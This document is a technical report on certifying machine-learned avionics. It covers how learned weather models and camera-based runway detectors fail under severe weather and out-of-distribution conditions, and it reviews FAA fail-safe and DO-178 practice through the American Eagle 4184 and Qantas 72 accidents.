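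Human oversight therefore works best as a safeguard when the problem develops slowly and the crew has evidence that doesn't come from the faulty system, as with a sick passenger or a doubtful choice of airport. It is weakest in sudden failures with misleading displays. An applicant who counts on the pilot to handle a failure should have to test unwarned crews with the full set of alerts, much as the NTSB recommended, and should not get credit merely for having a disconnect button.

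Learned systems make the diagnosis even harder. A crew can look up what alternate law does, but they can't look up why a learned landing aid marked the wrong strip of ground as the runway. They then need another way to find the runway, such as a radio landing aid or their own eyes. Fog may hide it from both the pilots and the aid's camera.

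## Severe weather

When fog hides a runway from both a camera and the pilots, the camera-based system and its human backup fail together. Thunderstorms at a busy airport cause the same problem on a larger scale. Rain and hail degrade the sensors of every aircraft nearby. Pilots ask to fly around the worst weather, and controllers must coordinate the detours on crowded radio frequencies. Waiting aircraft burn fuel, and the same storm may close the airports they would divert to.

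Severe weather is an unusual kind of distribution shift because it changes several conditions at once. If a manufacturer changes the camera in a landing aid, only the images change. A storm also affects the crew, the traffic and the available alternatives, so failures that a safety assessment treats as independent tend to coincide.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Two systems for locating a runway each fail on 1 approach in 10,000 in clear air and on half of all approaches in dense fog, and 1 approach in 100 takes place in dense fog. Each system then fails on about 0.51% of approaches overall. An engineer who assumed independence would multiply the two rates and expect both to fail on 0.0026% of approaches. The true figure is almost a hundred times higher:

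0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.25%

Engineers can reduce the overlap by combining sensors that work on different physical principles. But *Toward Environment-Aware LAE* (2026), which covers sensing for drones and other low-flying aircraft, argues that cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) have correlated weaknesses and often fail together. This claim seems too strong for radar in fog. In an experiment in *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026), camera-based navigation failed in dense fog almost as soon as the vehicle moved, while radar-based navigation kept estimating the vehicle's position.

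Infrared cameras and lidar are less help, because fog and heavy rain weaken both, as *Enhancing Low-Altitude Airspace Security* (2025) notes. Radar on a small aircraft has shorter range and trouble measuring angles, because there is room for only a few antennas and little power for them. Snow and ice can build up on the cover of any sensor, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in road vehicles.

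### How learned weather models work

Airlines and traffic managers would rather avoid storms than fly through them, so they depend on forecasts, as SMART does when it looks for gaps between storms. A physics-based forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations for motion, heat and moisture in small steps. A learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network M that turns the state x at one time into the state a few hours later:

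x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t); θ)

The network then takes its own output as the next input, so a five-day forecast needs 20 such steps. It is trained on past weather to set its parameters θ, usually with ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that blends observations with a physics-based model. ERA5's grid points are about 28 km apart at the equator. Once trained, learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues.

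Training a weather model reduces its average error over the whole globe and many years, and extremes contribute little to that average. Tropical cyclones cover about 0.5% of grid points in climate simulations. If a model's squared error were the same everywhere and then doubled inside cyclones, the global average would rise by just 0.5%. Some possible storms are missing from the training data, because the part of the ERA5 dataset usually used for training covers less than 40 years.

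### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

Sun and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet, a learned global weather model, could infer the behaviour of violent storms from weaker ones. They trained it from scratch on five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015, five times per version with different random starting parameters, which gave 25 models. They tested these models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class. Lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and all 20 fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa) in ERA5.

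| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good as with full data |
| No strong cyclones | All data with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also about a quarter | Far too weak |
| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | The same, for that region only | Some skill in that region |
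| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | The same, for that region only | Some skill in that region |

The second row shows that having less data does not explain the third set of models' poor results. In their forecasts, storms strengthened correctly at first, but the strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the lowest pressure in the models' tropical training data, and pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When a storm was already below 988 hPa at the start of a forecast, the models predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 mph in a day in 2023, but every forecast from these models showed it weakening at first.

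An airline with such a forecast would expect a moderate storm and have no sign that anything was wrong. The usual quality checks would not have revealed the problem either, because all three sets of models that Sun and colleagues compared were about equally good at predicting ordinary global weather and the storms' tracks.

A check on the range of each input might also have missed the problem, because pressures below 988 hPa were common in the training data. Those pressures came from storms outside the tropics, which draw their energy from a different process. Only a check that considered pressure and latitude together would have marked the test storms as unfamiliar. The models did learn from storms of the same kind in other regions. Models trained without strong cyclones from the Western Pacific still predicted strengthening there, and for 3 of 13 storms they did as well as the models trained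 on the full data.

The experiment is well controlled, but it covers only one fairly old model and one hazard. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other learned models because those models are trained in much the same way, but the researchers did not test this.

### Do physics-based models still win on records?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, asked a similar question of several models and all land outside Antarctica. Their comparison first appeared in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a grid point went beyond anything in ERA5 for that point and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.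 (One heatwave can produce thousands, because neighbouring points count separately.)

In one comparison, three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, mostly had smaller errors across all weather than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast length, and its lead was greatest for forecasts of a few days. The same pattern held in 2018.

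The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit near its most extreme training value. They also tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they had the same training data, so two of them would be poor backups for each other.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues dispute the comparison in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026). The learned models in the earlier study give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which pushes them towards the average of the possible outcomes. If 30 °C and 40 °C are equally likely, the best forecast by this measure is 35 °C. If the old record is 38 °C, that forecast misses a new record that had an even chance of happening. HRES is one physically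 possible run, so it could predict either temperature.

Newer learned models avoid this by producing an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts that gives a probability for each outcome. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat over land in 2022. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record was set and 0 if not.

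| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics-based | Baseline | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

WeatherNext 2's probabilities were also more reliable. About 48% more records occurred than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble had implied, while the number implied by WeatherNext 2 was within a few percent of the actual count. Zhang and colleagues had expected ensembles of learned models to have similar trouble with records, because those models train on the same history. That expectation now looks wrong for heat records.

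The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own analysis of conditions at the start of each forecast. It contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The two learned ensembles lost much of their advantage when checked against ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble predicted records better at some forecast lengths. The learned ensembles did better again when checked against 5,778 weather stations, although 50–52% of station records were still hotter than all their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

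*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted cyclone positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN underestimated peak winds in the earlier part of the forecast, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. An airline could use FGN's track forecasts to decide which airports to avoid, but it should be more careful about relying on FGN for an airport at the edge of the storm, where the wind forecast determines whether aircraft can land. The study included only storms that formed, so it could not measure false alarms.

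The evidence supports using learned ensembles to forecast heat and storm tracks. For peak winds, dispatchers should also use physics-based forecasts, and they should distrust any single learned forecast of near-record conditions.

### Turbulence, thunderstorms and icing

These studies mostly leave out the hazards that matter most to aircraft in flight. Record heat lengthens take-off runs, but turbulence accounts for 71% of the accidents caused by atmospheric conditions, according to a figure cited in *Predictive Modeling of High-Altitude Clear Air Turbulence in the United States* (2026). Clear-air turbulence is especially hard to avoid because there are no clouds to show where it is.

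The eddies that shake an airliner are roughly 100 metres to 2 km across, far smaller than the spacing of the global grid, so forecasters calculate indicators from the larger flow, such as how quickly the wind changes with height, and relate them to reports from aircraft. Machine learning suits the second step. The 2026 study used more than 16,000 pilot reports and 19 indicators. It also cites work from 2020 in which a random forest, a learned model that combines many decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.906 for turbulence six hours ahead. In about 91% of pairs of one turbulent and one calm case, the model rated the turbulent one as riskier.

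AUC is useful for comparing routes, but it does not depend on how common turbulence is, so a dispatcher cannot use it to work out what share of warnings would be false. Pilot reports are also an uneven sample. Crews avoid places where they expect severe turbulence, which leaves few reports from the conditions most important for training a model.

Thunderstorms and icing pose similar forecasting problems. A storm cell may be only a few kilometres wide and grow within half an hour. Icing depends on droplets that stay liquid below freezing and then freeze onto the aircraft, and two clouds at the same temperature can contain very different amounts of these droplets. Zhang and colleagues excluded rain and snow from their comparison because ERA5's precipitation data have large regional biases, which a network trained on the data could learn. Success with heat, which varies smoothly over large areas,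 is weak evidence that a model can forecast these hazards.

### Manufacturing storms for training

Researchers can try to simulate violent storms that are missing from the record. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that calculates how a small change in the starting conditions alters the outcome, then adjusted those conditions step by step until the storm turned west towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found similar results for four other hurricanes.

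Such storms could fill the gap that Sun and colleagues created on purpose. But their realism depends on the weather model that produced them, and it cannot be checked against observations because the storms never happened. Sun and colleagues prefer physics-based models because generative AI has not been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond those in its training data. If the generating model produced unrealistic storms, the forecasting model would learn its errors, and testing on more storms from the same source would not reveal them.

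### Finding a runway in bad visibility

Vision-based landing also has a shortage of examples, because good images of bad weather are hard to get. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), which describes a drone image dataset, explains that flying in heavy rain or dense fog was impractical, so the dataset's developers added weather to clear images. Airliners fly in such conditions, but so rarely that even a large collection contains few examples. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026) used an Airbus collection of real approaches that includes night and varied weather. It has 6,730 training images from 95 airports, but its 683 test images come from only 38 approaches. If 1 approach in 100 were in dense fog, a test set of 38 approaches would probably contain none.

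Fog removes information quickly. The contrast C that remains between a runway and its surroundings falls exponentially with distance d:

C = C₀ · e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the contrast without fog and β measures the fog's density. Visibility is roughly 3/β, the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. A runway 1,000 metres away keeps about 37% of its contrast when visibility is 3,000 metres, 14% at 1,500 metres and less than 2% at 750 metres. A system can therefore go from working well to failing completely over a fairly narrow range of visibility.

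*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added ten levels of artificial fog to images of drones seen from the ground. The detection score fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, and most of the loss came in light to moderate fog. A test using only clear and foggy images would not have shown where the system became unreliable.

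Other conditions cause different errors. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested how a runway detector trained on real daytime images performed at night. *A versatile real-time vision-led runway localisation system for enhanced autonomy* describes a drone system that finds the sides of a runway. *AegisBench* (2026) tests how well learned detectors find people in drone images, a search-and-rescue task that also requires detecting small objects from the air.

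| Task | Condition | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runway | Night, real images | Average precision (out of 100) | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Runway sides | Fog and crosswind, simulated | F1 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| People | Rain, artificial | Share found | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| People | Low light, artificial | Share found | 0.891 | 0.000 |
| People | Glare on water, artificial | Share of detections that were correct | 0.967 | 0.513 |

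(Average precision is high when a detector finds most runways, draws its boxes close to their true outlines and raises few false alarms.)

If an applicant averaged these results into one robustness score, the score would hide the total failure in low light. Glare poses a different danger because it raised false detections from 33 to 655. A landing aid that marks a wet road as a runway could mislead the crew, whereas one that finds no runway at least gives them a reason to go around.

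*AegisBench* also includes haze from dust and from smoke, which left almost the same contrast in the image. Dust was worse in all 18 comparisons. A landing aid that checked only whether contrast was within its permitted range would treat the two alike.

### Do synthetic images of bad weather help?

Chigot and colleagues had 1,000 real daytime training images from 19 airports. They used a commercial flight simulator to generate 10,000 more, half of them night scenes, covering 199 airports. They tested on 200 real day images and 200 real night images from eight other airports.

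On real night images, the detector trained only on real daytime images scored 15.2. Detectors trained with synthetic images scored between 42.0 and 43.8, whether or not their training also included real images. The best mixture of real and synthetic images also raised the daytime score, from 58.6 to 67.5. Even the best night score, however, was well below the 58.6 that the detector trained only on real images scored in daytime.

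The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from training on night images. The synthetic set was also ten times larger and covered ten times as many airports, and Chigot and colleagues gave no night scores for detectors trained only on synthetic daytime images. They also did not test fog, rain or snow. Night may be one of the easier conditions to simulate, since runway lights follow standard patterns. The appearance of snow on a runway varies more because it depends on wind, ploughs and traffic.

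Fog training helped in the drone experiment too. It raised the detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, by up to 0.32, but lowered the score in clear air by 9.1%. The detector worked in thicker fog than before, though its performance still collapsed in the thickest. Both the training and the test used artificial fog, so the gain in real fog could be smaller.

Simulated tests can also be too easy. In the study of runway sides, a standard programmed edge detector and a learned one both scored 0.79 on clear simulated video. On clear real video, the programmed detector scored only 0.50 and the learned one scored 0.75, a difference that the clear simulated test did not reveal.

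It is also hard to predict which training images will help. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a study of road scenes, training on real images of snow and rain improved performance in fog more than training on real images of fog did. Among synthetic images, those of night and rain helped most overall. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which removing fog from images before detection generally worked less well than training on bad-weather images.

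Developers should therefore train detectors on plenty of synthetic weather but be cautious about treating it as evidence that a detector works. A detector that fails in simulated fog will probably fail in real fog, but one that passes still needs testing on real images.

### Staying out of the weather or operating in it

The designer of a camera-based landing aid can exclude bad weather from its operational design domain (ODD) or include it and try to make the system work in those conditions. Excluding it means developers need fewer images and tests, and many large airports already have radio landing aids that guide programmed autopilots to the runway in fog. But cameras would help most at airports without such equipment, where an aid restricted to clear weather would be unavailable when pilots need it most.

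Sometimes the limit comes from the data rather than from a safety decision. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes about 110,000 synthetic images of runways at major airports, made with five tools. The images show only optimal weather so that the tools could be compared, since some cannot render darkness or storms. This is sensible for a research dataset, but a company that trained a system on it would have no images of foggy approaches, despite the dataset's size.

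Staying out of severe weather works only if the system or the crew notices it in time. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers the last 6 km in about 83 seconds, and the last 2 km in about 28, so a fog bank 2 km from the runway leaves little time to react. Liu and Wu note in *An intelligent hybrid machine learning framework for low-visibility reconstruction for airport transportation* (2026) that current methods often respond slowly to sudden local fog and raise frequent false alarms. Learned systems could help. In *MAVEN* (2026), Khelifi, Johnson and colleagues estimated visibility in flight with 88% accuracy from a camera alone and over 96% with additional inputs. Even with those inputs, up to one estimate in 25 was wrong, and mistaking fog for clear air is much worse than mistaking clear air for fog.

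The policy also depends on having another airport to divert to. Airports in the same valley or on the same coast often have fog at the same time, so a second alternate may be no more usable than the first. An aircraft that has already diverted once may lack the fuel to do so again. Some crews will also enter bad weather unexpectedly, because the forecast was wrong or the hazard was invisible. A system that was never trained on fog will then encounter it on a real approach, and its designers may have no idea what it will do.

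Designing the system to operate in severe weather reduces these risks but requires more testing. Four conditions at ten levels of severity, by day and by night, make 80 test cases, not counting combinations of conditions. The designer may also have to add radar and accept somewhat worse performance in clear air. A storm worse than any tested is always possible, and a crew that has used the system successfully in moderate fog may trust it in thick fog, where they cannot check its output by eye.

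The operating rules for a first generation of learned landing aids should forbid bad weather, but developers should still train and test the systems for it. Training and testing should extend beyond the approved limits by as much as conditions can deteriorate before the aircraft gets away. If visibility can fall by 100 metres per second as an aircraft flies into a fog bank, and the crew need 10 seconds to notice and go around, a system approved for visibility of 1,500 metres or more has to behave acceptably down to 500 metres. At that point, it would be enough for the system to report reliably that it cannot find the runway. Some icing rules similarly require that an aircraft not approved for certain conditions can still detect them and leave safely.

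## How avionics certification has dealt with unforeseen inputs

Freezing drizzle brought down an airliner that had met the icing requirements of its day. Two decades later, in 2015, rules took effect that require aircraft to be able to leave icing conditions safely if they haven't been tested in them. Certification had trouble with conditions its rules didn't list long before anyone proposed machine learning for aircraft. Authorities have mainly responded by requiring designs that survive a failure whatever its cause, and by changing the rules after accidents. They developed both practices for hardware and programmed systems.

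### What "foreseeable" covers

Airliner equipment in the United States must meet section 25.1309 of the FAA's airworthiness standards, and EASA has a rule with the same number. Until 2024, the American version required equipment to perform its intended functions under any foreseeable operating condition. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) removed the word "foreseeable" from that requirement. Equipment that matters for safety must now perform as intended "under the airplane operating and environmental conditions".

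The FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines these conditions more narrowly than the rule's literal wording, which could include any condition an aircraft might ever meet. The operating conditions are the normal envelope in the flight manual, plus any changes to it for emergency procedures. The environmental conditions include turbulence, lightning, strong radio fields and precipitation, but applicants need to consider them only up to the severity set by existing standards and precedent. Applicants also have to consider conditions inside the aircraft, such as vibration, heat from nearby equipment, leaking fluids and variations in electrical power.

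An engineer therefore doesn't have to predict the worst possible lightning strike, because a standard specifies the same test for every manufacturer. This makes approval predictable and gives the authority something definite to check. But it leaves out weather worse than the standard and any hazard that has no standard yet, even if pilots know it well. It can also miss combinations of factors. The guidance asks applicants to combine aggravating factors only if they expect those factors to occur together, so an applicant who treats heavy rain and a crowded radio frequency as unrelated may never assess them together.

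### Surviving failures whatever their cause

The fail-safe principle makes up for some of these gaps. Applicants have to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. They don't need to know why it would fail. A hydraulic pump might seize because of a worn bearing, dirty fluid or something no engineer has thought of. If a second pump with its own fluid can take over, the aircraft survives in each case. Engineers can list the ways a pump can fail much more completely than they can list the causes.

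The 2024 guidance lists eleven techniques for achieving this, almost unchanged from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988). They include backup systems, physical separation, warnings to the crew and limits on how far damage can spread. One is a safety margin for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions", which is about as close as the guidance comes to addressing unknown inputs directly. The FAA notes that a single technique is seldom enough. According to the 1988 version, even a long service record without a particular failure "can never be enough" to dismiss that failure.

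A backup is useless if it has already failed without anyone noticing. Before 2024, the American rules did not prevent the approval of a design in which one hidden failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. Applicants now have to show that adding more protection is impractical, that the hidden failure is present no more than one-thousandth of the time, and that the further failure is rare enough. Suppose a backup fails once in a million hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. The probability that it has failed by the time of the check is about 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 10⁻³, which just meets the limit. To reach the catastrophic target, the main system must then fail no more than once in a million hours:

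10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This change also came slowly. EASA had adopted similar criteria in 2020. According to Aviation Week's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024), the American revision addressed four recommendations from three accident investigations, and the oldest recommendation dated from 1999.

If an applicant can't show that two failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure. Flight control manufacturers therefore often use dissimilar designs, with different processors and programs written by separate teams, so that one programming error is less likely to disable every computer.

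The same reasoning works for learned components because it concerns the effect of a wrong output, whatever its cause. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) applied it to a prototype whose neural networks use electrical behaviour to identify which lamp is connected to an aircraft's computer. If the network mistook another device for a lamp, the computer could power it incorrectly and start a fire, which they classed as catastrophic. A shared fault could also put out all the emergency lighting. They concluded that parts of the emergency version needed redundant and dissimilar designs.

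Dissimilar designs can still go wrong in the same way. Two teams that receive the same mistaken requirement will both implement it, and the ice that blocked the probes on Air France 447 would have affected any computer that relied on them. FAA guidance distinguishes a failure, in which something stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in a requirement. The fail-safe principle works best against failures, but software problems are mostly errors.

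### How software earns approval

Engineers used to find errors in simple systems by testing them exhaustively. In complex systems, according to the FAA guidance, engineers may be unable to identify every state, or there may be too many to test. A program that reads two 16-bit numbers can receive 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different pairs. If its output depends on the last ten pairs, there are about 10⁹⁶ possible sequences.

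No one can count the errors that remain in software after testing. In 1988 the FAA gave this as its reason for keeping software out of the probability calculations and referring applicants to DO-178, a standard from the American industry body RTCA. DO-178 first appeared in 1982, and revision A followed in 1985. Revision B introduced the five assurance levels still in use in 1992, and revision C added supplements on newer methods, including mathematical proof, in 2011.

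DO-178 requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code they can't trace back. They also write tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would tend to confirm whatever the code already does.

A made-up requirement for a landing gear warning shows how this works:

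*The software shall sound a warning when the height is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down. It shall accept heights from −20 to 2,500 feet. If the height is outside this range or marked invalid, or if no height arrives for one second, the software shall keep the warning silent and display a fault message.*

| Test | Height in feet | Landing gear | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
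| 1. Normal | 499 | Not locked | Warning |
| 2. Normal | 500 | Not locked | No warning |
| 3. Normal | 499 | Locked | No warning |
| 4. Abnormal | 499, marked invalid | Not locked | Fault message, no warning |
| 5. Abnormal | −2,000 | Not locked | Fault message, no warning |
| 6. Abnormal | None for one second | Not locked | Fault message, no warning |

The abnormal cases are robustness tests. In a real project, they would also cover problems such as power interruptions, calculations that overflow and messages that arrive in the wrong order. Software assurance uses these tests to deal with bad inputs, and they catch many of them. The software doesn't need to determine whether a height of −2,000 feet came from a broken wire or a faulty sensor.

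Engineers then measure structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and at level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 to 4 do this for the gear warning, because tests 2, 3 and 4 each change one condition from test 1, and each change silences the warning. Three conditions have eight combinations, but these four tests are enough. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but the minimum is usually 11 tests.

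If some code never runs during the tests, engineers may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may serve no purpose. But structural coverage cannot reveal a missing requirement if no code was written for it either. Suppose the height sensor sticks at 1,000 feet and keeps marking its reading as valid. Even though the software had passed all six tests and might have full coverage, it would give no warning as the aircraft landed with its gear up. A comparison with a second sensor could catch the fault if someone thought to require it.

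Engineers learn even less from structural coverage of a neural network. A typical network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single picture of a runway can exercise almost all of the code. Engineers also cannot trace the network's parameters back to requirements. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether the existing standards were compatible with machine learning. Luettig and colleagues concluded that the standards do not apply directly to it.

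### Special conditions for new technology

Regulators can also fail to anticipate a whole technology when they write general rules. When a design has a novel or unusual feature that the standards don't adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are binding rules for that design. These must provide safety equivalent to that of the general standards. Special conditions let the agency gain experience with a technology before it writes a general rule. The FAA regulated much of the newer flight control technology this way until the 2024 revision brought it under general rules.

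Certification depends on people anticipating what could go wrong. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, and Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries overheated in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The NTSB later recommended that the FAA make sure applicants identify and justify the assumptions in safety assessments of new technology.

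Boeing's changes included a steel enclosure that vents smoke and gas outside the aircraft. The enclosure contains an overheating battery whatever the cause, so the fail-safe principle helped even though the prediction was wrong. If authorities write special conditions for a learned system, they should also limit what its wrong outputs can do, because they are unlikely to list every input that could produce one.

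### Freezing drizzle and American Eagle 4184

For decades the FAA defined the icing conditions for certifying airliners in Appendix C, a set of limits on the temperature, droplet size, water content and extent of icing clouds. Engineers call these limits the icing envelope. It resembles an operational design domain (ODD), but it applies to the whole aircraft, and government researchers derived it from measurements. It was supposed to include 99% of icing encounters.

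At one icing encounter in a hundred, an airline with 100,000 flights a year that met icing on one flight in 20 would still go outside the Appendix C envelope about 50 times a year. Authorities and manufacturers assumed that an aircraft that passed the Appendix C tests would have enough margin for icing outside the envelope. This assumption held for most large airliners, according to the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, a review of an accident in which the margin was not enough.

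On 31 October 1994, American Eagle flight 4184, an ATR 72 turboprop, was circling in icing conditions, waiting to land in Chicago. The wings had rubber boots along their front edges that inflated to crack off ice. Designers typically decide how far back such protection should reach by calculating where droplets 40 microns across will hit. The drops in freezing drizzle are larger, so the airflow around the wing deflects them less and they strike further back. The boots removed some ice, but a ridge remained behind them, in front of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft.

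As the aircraft descended, a ridge of ice disturbed the airflow, and the air forced over the ailerons, which had no hydraulic power to hold them in place. The autopilot disconnected about half a second after the ailerons began to move, and the aircraft rolled 77 degrees to the right. The crew could not recover, and the crash killed all 68 people on board. The programmed autopilot did not cause the ice, but by flying the aircraft, it may have kept the pilots from feeling a change in the controls. The FAA later prohibited using the autopilot on this and similar aircraft when there were signs of severe icing.

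Investigators disagreed about whether anyone should have foreseen the accident. The smaller ATR 42, which has nearly the same design, had rolled unexpectedly in severe icing five times between 1988 and January 1994. The FAA argued that a stall caused each of those rolls, whereas airflow moved the ailerons on flight 4184. France's BEA likewise found that authorities and the manufacturer had studied earlier incidents outside the envelope without anticipating this mechanism. The NTSB (1996) blamed a series of failures by the French and American authorities and the manufacturer.

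Five unexpected rolls in similar weather were reason enough to restrict flight in those conditions while engineers looked for the cause. The FAA's defence that nobody had predicted the exact mechanism is therefore weak, though it may well be true. Fail-safe design already requires engineers to plan for failures they can't explain, and the same caution could have applied to the weather.

Fixes to the aircraft itself came fairly quickly. An Air Force tanker sprayed an ATR 72 with artificial drizzle, and a ridge of ice formed behind the de-icing boots. In further flights with artificial ice shapes, the aircraft behaved almost as flight 4184 had. The manufacturer extended the boots, and the FAA made the change compulsory. The agency also issued directives for 27 models, listing the signs of severe icing and procedures for leaving it.

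The FAA also had manufacturers check similar aircraft for the same aileron problem, and all had acceptable control forces. One of the models tested in artificial drizzle was the Embraer EMB-120. In January 1997, an EMB-120 crashed in Michigan, killing 29 people, after ice had built up on its wings and its speed had fallen too low. The manufacturers had checked for the mechanism that caused the previous accident, but ice can make an aircraft uncontrollable in other ways.

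Changing the general rule took much longer:

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1981 | NTSB makes recommendations on aircraft icing |
| 1994 | American Eagle 4184 crashes |
| 1996 | NTSB recommends adding freezing drizzle and freezing rain to the envelope |
| 1997 | FAA asks an advisory committee to define the new conditions |
| 2005 | Committee sends its proposals to the FAA |
| 2010 | FAA publishes a proposed rule |
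| 2014 | FAA publishes the final rule |

According to *AT73, en-route, Roselawn IN USA, 1994*, a summary of the investigation, the accident "may not have occurred" if the FAA had acted more positively on the 1981 recommendations. The delay may also have mattered for other hazards. In 1997 the FAA had also asked the committee to consider clouds that mix water with ice crystals, and the effect of new icing requirements on airspeed systems. When Air France 447 crashed in 2009, probably after ice crystals had blocked its airspeed probes, the FAA had not yet proposed the rule.

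The final rule, the FAA's *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014), added freezing drizzle and freezing rain to the certification requirements in a new Appendix O, and added ice crystals for engines and some sensors. The drizzle requirements cover new airliner designs that weigh less than 60,000 pounds or have controls that the airflow can move. A manufacturer can show that the aircraft flies safely in all or a defined part of the new conditions. It can also decline to seek approval for them, but the aircraft must then be able to detect the conditions and leave them safely.

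Some commenters objected that researchers had collected too little data to define the new limits. They noted that Appendix O contains no clouds with more than 0.45 grams of water per cubic metre, although other published measurements existed. The FAA replied that it had used all the available research flights, and that the broad collection was statistically similar to the data behind Appendix C. It had not used the University of Wyoming's measurements to set the water limits because the university's aircraft lacked probes that could tell drops from ice particles. This is a reasonable ground for exclusion, but the rarer a condition is, the fewer measurements there are to define its limits, so the new boundary may also be wrong.

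### Qantas 72

The icing envelope left out a kind of weather, while the missing case on Qantas flight 72 was a pattern of bad data from a single unit. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply speed, attitude and angle of attack, began sending false values in short bursts, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers, which were programmed rather than trained, pitched the nose down sharply.

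The command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, at least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed almost three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

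The A330's computers had a filter to protect them against exactly this kind of fault. They compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of these differed markedly from the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. A simplified example with invented angles shows the problem:

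| Time in seconds | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Value used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (average of units 1 and 2) |
| 0.1 | 50° | 2° | 2° | 2° (memorised) |
| 0.5 | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (memorised) |
| 1.3 | 50° | 2° | 2° | 26° (average of units 1 and 2) |

The wing would be deeply stalled at 26 degrees, so the computers responded correctly to a false value by lowering the nose. Two of the three units worked normally throughout the flight and provided the data needed to reject the spike.

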